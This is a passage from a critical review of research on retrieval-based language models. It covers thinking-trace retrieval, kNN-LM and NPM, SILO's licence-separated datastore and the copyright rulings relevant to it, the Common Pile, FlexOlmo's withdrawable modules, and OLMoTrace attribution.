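Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), again including Min, instead built the datastore from thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, they collected traces that a Gemini 2 model had produced on 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. A cheaper model rewrote the traces as steps, as the central idea, or as likely mistakes and how to avoid them. All three rewrites together cost under $65. For a new problem, the system retrieves three of the rewritten texts and adds them to the prompt as hints.

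On 60 competition problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, retrieving traces raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 53.3% to 83.3%, that of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 78.3% to 85.0%, and GPT-5's from 86.7% to 93.3%. With CompactDS, the same models scored 58.3%, 80.0% and 88.3%, though with a different retriever. Gains from traces were smaller in science and programming. For GPT-5, the shorter solutions saved more than the longer prompts added, so the average cost per question fell by about 15%.

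Each AIME figure is the best result from five versions of the datastore, and the best version was different for each model. GPT-5's gain amounts to four problems. Some of Gemini's much larger gain may come from finishing its responses within the token limit, which was normally 16,000. In the one case that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval broke off before reaching an answer. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the traces for the same 59,000 problems, Gemini's score fell to 45.0%, below its score without retrieval.

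In the thesis, Min hoped that a datastore would take over the memorising and leave the reasoning to the model, but here the datastore also supplies part of the reasoning.

### Which design won

| | Retrieval augmentation | Nonparametric softmax |
|---|---|---|
| What each stored vector represents | A passage | A token |
| Where the stored text has its effect | In the model's input | In the final prediction |
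| Text used at one time | A few passages, limited by the length of the input | Thousands of matching tokens |
| Use with a closed commercial model | Possible | Needs access to the model's internal vectors |
| Main cost | Longer inputs | A much larger index and slower search |

Min favours the nonparametric softmax in the thesis, arguing that it scales better as the datastore grows and generalises better to unfamiliar kinds of text. Min and the two advisers make the same claim in the 2025 journal version. The evidence comes from the SILO experiments, which used an older method related to NPM called kNN-LM. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal et al., 2019) introduced kNN-LM, which blends a model's ordinary next-token prediction with one taken from similar contexts in the datastore. NPM is the extreme case, using only the prediction from the datastore.

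kNN-LM reliably lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Whether that makes it more useful is another matter. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, had a small GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia with and without the method. Perplexity on real text fell from 14.8 to 12.6, but human judges preferred the plain model's continuations 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Only 42% of tokens had become easier to predict. The average improved because some of those improved a great deal, while most tokens became slightly harder. Retrieval also grew less reliable as the text went on, probably because the model was searching with its own output.

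In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found a similar gap with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. kNN-LM helped somewhat with tasks such as judging sentiment, but it usually lowered scores on tasks that require reasoning. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The method retrieved actors from the first series but did not combine the two facts. Even when the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the retrieved tokens, Llama 3 scored only 46.4% on Natural Questions.

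Neither study tested NPM, which might have done better because, unlike most of the models tested, it was trained to use retrieved tokens. But Wang and colleagues also tested TRIME, a model trained with retrieval, and its writing did not improve either. The evidence for the nonparametric softmax therefore comes mostly from perplexity and tasks with short answers.

NPM also takes up a lot of disk space, as Min acknowledges in the thesis. Its index of Wikipedia, about 810 million tokens, took up 1.4 terabytes. At that rate, an index of MassiveDS would need roughly 2,400 terabytes. No one appears to have compared the two designs at anything like that scale, so Min's claim about scaling could still be right, but testing it would be very expensive.

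Most researchers have chosen retrieval augmentation. Shao and colleagues called it dominant in 2024 and noted that it works even with models whose internals are closed. Min's later work on large datastores (MassiveDS, CompactDS and the thinking traces) also uses it, adding retrieved text to the prompt of an existing model without further training the retriever or the model. Min criticised this practice in 2025 when calling for new architectures, but so far it has produced the better results.

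## Keeping copyrighted text out of a model's parameters

Developers can delete a text from a datastore, which is a reason to use one even where it adds little accuracy. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model performs when all its legally risky text is in the datastore and none is in the training data.

### Sorting text by licence

The team sorted text into four groups. Text in the public domain, such as Shakespeare's plays, has no restrictions. Software under the MIT, Apache or BSD licence can be reused on light conditions, such as including a copy of the licence. Attribution licences, which cover Wikipedia, require credit to the author. The team treated everything else as high-risk, including any web page whose licence was unclear.

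The first three groups make up the Open License Corpus, which has 228 billion tokens from 17 sources. The main version of SILO was trained without the attribution group, because it is unclear what giving credit would mean for a language model. On one reading, every output would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it. The remaining groups had 99.6 billion tokens, of which 59% were code, 27% legal text, 2.9% books and 0.2% news. By comparison, the Pile, a common training set of 332 billion tokens with a lot of copyrighted material, is 14% books and 25% general web pages.

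Even this corpus carries some risk. A book that is out of copyright in the United States may still be protected elsewhere, and the team did not filter out personal information. Min and colleagues also warn that relying on old books could worsen a model's racial bias.

### Two ways to consult the datastore

SILO has 1.3 billion parameters, and the team tried two ways to connect it to a datastore. The simpler one is retrieval augmentation, in which BM25 selects the block of text most similar to the model's input so far.

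The other method, kNN-LM, changes the prediction directly. In advance, it stores every token in the datastore along with a vector for the text that led up to it. At inference, the model computes a vector for the current text *x* and finds the stored vectors nearest to it. Each of these contexts then votes for the token that followed it:

$$P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i/\tau}}$$

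Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to context *i*, *v*ᵢ is the token that followed it, and τ controls how quickly votes weaken with distance. (The formula printed in the paper and the thesis omits the exponential. Read literally, it would give more distant contexts more weight.) The final prediction mixes the votes with the model's ordinary prediction, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)$$

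The thesis illustrates the method with the phrase "German hockey star Leon", which should continue with "Draisaitl". Suppose the model alone gives "Draisaitl" a probability of 0.10 and "Black", the surname of a well-known investor, 0.30. The search finds two contexts followed by "Draisaitl", at distances 1 and 2, and one followed by "Black", at distance 3. With τ = 1, their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Normalizing these gives "Draisaitl" 0.503/0.553, or 0.91, and "Black" 0.09. With λ = 0.5, the final probabilities are about 0.50 for "Draisaitl" and 0.20 for "Black".

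The team measured success by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the example, the datastore lowers perplexity on the single word "Draisaitl" from 10 to about 2.

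### How close SILO came to Pythia

The team compared SILO with Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation. Without a datastore, SILO matched Pythia on the kinds of text that the Open License Corpus covers well. Perplexity on court documents was 5.7 for SILO and 5.6 for Pythia, and on out-of-copyright books it was 12.5 for SILO and 13.1 for Pythia. SILO did much worse on most other text. The team then added datastores for eight kinds of text that were mostly or entirely absent from SILO's training data.

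| Perplexity on | SILO alone | SILO with text added to input | SILO with kNN-LM | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
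| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, kNN-LM closed 91% of the gap with Pythia (given as 90% in the abstract), while adding text to the input closed 27%. The kNN-LM average is raised by news and clinical notes, where it beat Pythia by a wide margin. It remained far behind in other domains, and closed only 28% of the gap on books, where copyright matters most. If each domain is capped at 100%, the average over the eight domains is about 76%.

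The test also favoured SILO. Each kind of text had its own datastore, drawn from the same collection as the test text, so SILO could retrieve from news articles when predicting news articles. Pythia had no datastore in this comparison, and it also improved when the team added one. SILO beat Pythia by the widest margins on a news collection and a clinical notes collection, neither of which was among the Pile's named sources, although the Pile's web pages do include news.

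Min writes in the thesis that this approach performs "on par" with models trained on all web data, and Min and the two advisers write in the journal version that it "matches" them. The results do not support this, because SILO was still behind on four of the eight kinds of text and was compared with only one small model. The comparison also measured only perplexity, and in later studies of kNN-LM, perplexity fell but the model's writing and reasoning did not improve. Min was more cautious in the 2025 interview with ACM, saying that leaving all copyrighted text out of training could cause a significant drop in performance and that this trade-off needed more research.

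Min and colleagues suggest that a larger datastore might close the remaining gaps. Perplexity fell steadily as the datastore grew. On a separate Wikipedia test, it went from 16.8 with 51 million tokens to 14.2 with about a billion, a drop of roughly 0.6 for each doubling of the datastore. At that rate, matching Pythia's 9.0 would take around 400 billion tokens, more than thirty times the Wikipedia text in the Pile. Text from other sources might help, but it would probably be less relevant.

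Further tests suggested that SILO's parameters were its main weakness. Perplexity improved a great deal when the team used Pythia for the ordinary prediction and kept SILO's vectors for the search. It improved much less when they used Pythia's vectors for the search and kept SILO's prediction. This also explains why adding retrieved text to the input did poorly, since that method relies on SILO's parameters to use the text. However, the version tested was basic, with a single retrieved block. Combining predictions from ten blocks lowered perplexity on news from 14.8 to 13.5, but took about ten times as long.

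kNN-LM slowed SILO more than adding text to the input did. On one graphics processor, SILO alone handled 1,829 tokens a second, compared with about 420 with text added to the input and 14 with kNN-LM and a billion-token datastore. A less thorough search raised the kNN-LM speed to 71 tokens a second with little loss of quality. The machine had a slow disk, so better hardware would narrow the difference.

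### Removing Harry Potter

To test the effect of removing text from the datastore, the team measured SILO's perplexity on each of J.K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels in turn, using a datastore of about a billion tokens from other books. When the datastore included the other six novels, perplexity averaged 12.9. Without them it was 16.5, close to the 17.4 that SILO scored with no datastore. Pythia, which had the novels in its training set, scored 10.1.

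A deleted book stops contributing by design, so the experiment only measures how much performance the model loses. In practice, removal would be harder than deleting seven files, because reviews, quotations and unauthorised copies would remain until someone found them.

The thesis uses the same novels to illustrate attribution. SILO had to predict the word "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, in a sixth-book passage about a mass breakout. The closest match in the datastore was a line from the fourth book in which a character recalls being sent there. A developer could show that line to the user or credit its owner.

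The team chose these examples and did not measure how often the top match was the one that mattered. For books, SILO used the 4,096 nearest contexts to predict each token, so a 500-token answer could involve about two million matches. Min's idea of paying owners whenever their text contributes would need a rule for dividing the money among them.

### Does retrieval lower the legal risk?

The legal argument for SILO relies partly on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider factors such as whether the use is commercial, how much of the work it takes and how it affects the work's value. Min and colleagues argue that developers who can credit owners and remove their work on request have a stronger defence. They acknowledge that developers may still need permission to put a work in the datastore, and that SILO does not stop a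 model from copying text from the datastore.

The design therefore moves some of the risk to the datastore, which holds a full copy of each work, while a model's parameters usually retain only parts. kNN-LM may also make copying more likely. Once the model has reproduced the start of a passage, the nearest context in the datastore will often come from that same passage, which raises the probability of the passage's next word.

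The main lawsuits were undecided when the team released SILO. The first major American rulings on training chatbots came in June 2025, and they were more favorable to training than SILO's premise would suggest. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful because the model's output could flood the market for the originals. Both were trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

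Alsup's distinction is a problem for SILO, because its datastore of books came from Books3, a collection of pirated copies. A developer who bought or licensed the books would be in a better position, but would still have to defend what the model does with them. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, and the US Copyright Office concluded in a pre-publication report of May 2025 that retrieval is less likely to be transformative when its purpose is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed news publishers to pursue a claim that summaries by Cohere, an AI company whose system can retrieve articles, infringed their copyright, but did not decide whether they had.

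A German decision from the same month further supports SILO's approach. A Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models count as copies inside the models. If other courts agree, keeping protected text out of the parameters would avoid one kind of infringement, though the datastore would still need a lawful basis.

The case is stronger under European data-protection law, because an operator can correct or erase personal data in a datastore without retraining. But the law may still require consent or another legal ground for holding the data. A datastore is therefore most useful to a developer who already has permission and needs to honour its terms, for instance when a licence expires.

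### Training on open text alone

If a model could learn enough from openly licensed text, it would have less need for a risky datastore. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested this in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained with similar compute but on unlicensed text. The Comma models did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations.

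This weakens SILO's premise that training only on open text greatly reduces performance. Part of SILO's drop in performance came from its small corpus, which was mostly code and law. The Common Pile is much larger and includes text under attribution licences, which the main version of SILO left out. In SILO's own experiments, adding attribution-licensed text lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.3 to 11.3, but on news only from 23.3 to 21.2.

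Comma's results don't rule out a performance loss from training only on openly licensed text. Llama 1 and 2 were already old in 2025, and Comma performed well below Qwen3, a newer model of similar size. But Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of licences from the effect of the amount of training data. Recent news and fiction seldom carry open licences, but a datastore could still supply them.

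### Modules that owners can withdraw

The SILO paper had suggested another way to separate risky text: training separate sets of parameters on it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) did this in *FlexOlmo* for owners who cannot share their data at all, such as hospitals. Min is the last-named author, and Hajishirzi, Zettlemoyer and Smith also took part. *FlexOlmo* is the closest Min's later work has come to the "decentralization" named in the thesis abstract.

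FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of several modules. An owner adds a module as follows:

1. The owner downloads a shared public model and copies its feedforward layers, the parts that process each token separately.
2. The owner trains only the copy, on private data. The original layers and the rest of the model stay fixed, which keeps modules from different owners compatible.
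3. The owner also trains a vector that represents the data. It starts as an average of vectors for sample documents.
4. The owner hands over the module and the vector, and the data stays where it was.

At inference, the router compares the current token's vector **x** with each owner's vector to get a score *r*ᵢ for each module *M*ᵢ. It picks a set *S* of the highest-scoring modules and adds up their outputs, using weights *w*ᵢ that rise with the scores:

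$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, M_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad w_i \propto e^{r_i}$$

To withdraw the data, the operator deletes the module and its vector. No retraining is necessary.

The team built models with up to 37 billion parameters and tested them on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained modules to the public model improved its results by a relative 41% on average and beat earlier ways of merging models by 10.1%. FlexOlmo also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts that used the same amount of computation and had access to all the data at once. On some tests, several modules together improved results even though no single module did.

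Most of the data owners were hypothetical. The team made seven datasets to stand in for private collections, and took the news and creative writing from the same web crawl as the public training data. Shi and colleagues treat the rest of that crawl as free to use, whereas SILO's rules would class it as high-risk. The shared model may therefore have been trained on copyrighted pages, which their owners cannot withdraw.

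Withdrawal is also coarser than in SILO. A newspaper could remove its whole archive by deleting a module, but removing one article would mean retraining the module. Handing over a module could also reveal some of the private text, because models can memorise their training data. Owners can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of individual documents. They also need the hardware to train a large module, which many individual authors do not have.

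### Matching outputs to training text

FlexOlmo can show which modules the router used, but not which documents influenced an answer. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, including Min, approached credit by matching answers to training text. Their tool searches the training text of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, up to 4.6 trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. It keeps the longer and more distinctive matches and shows the user documents that contain them within seconds.

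A match shows that the words were in the training data, which can help a user check a claim or notice copying. Liu and colleagues caution that this does not prove the document caused the answer. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the model might have produced it even if any one of them had been missing. The tool can also miss the real source if the model learned a fact from one wording and expressed it in another.

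To test whether a text caused a prediction, an operator can remove the text and see whether the prediction changes. An ordinary model must be retrained without the document, which takes far too much compute to do for each answer. With kNN-LM, the operator can delete the passage and recompute the prediction, as in the Harry Potter test. FlexOlmo allows the same check for a whole collection, but only SILO allows it for a single document without retraining.
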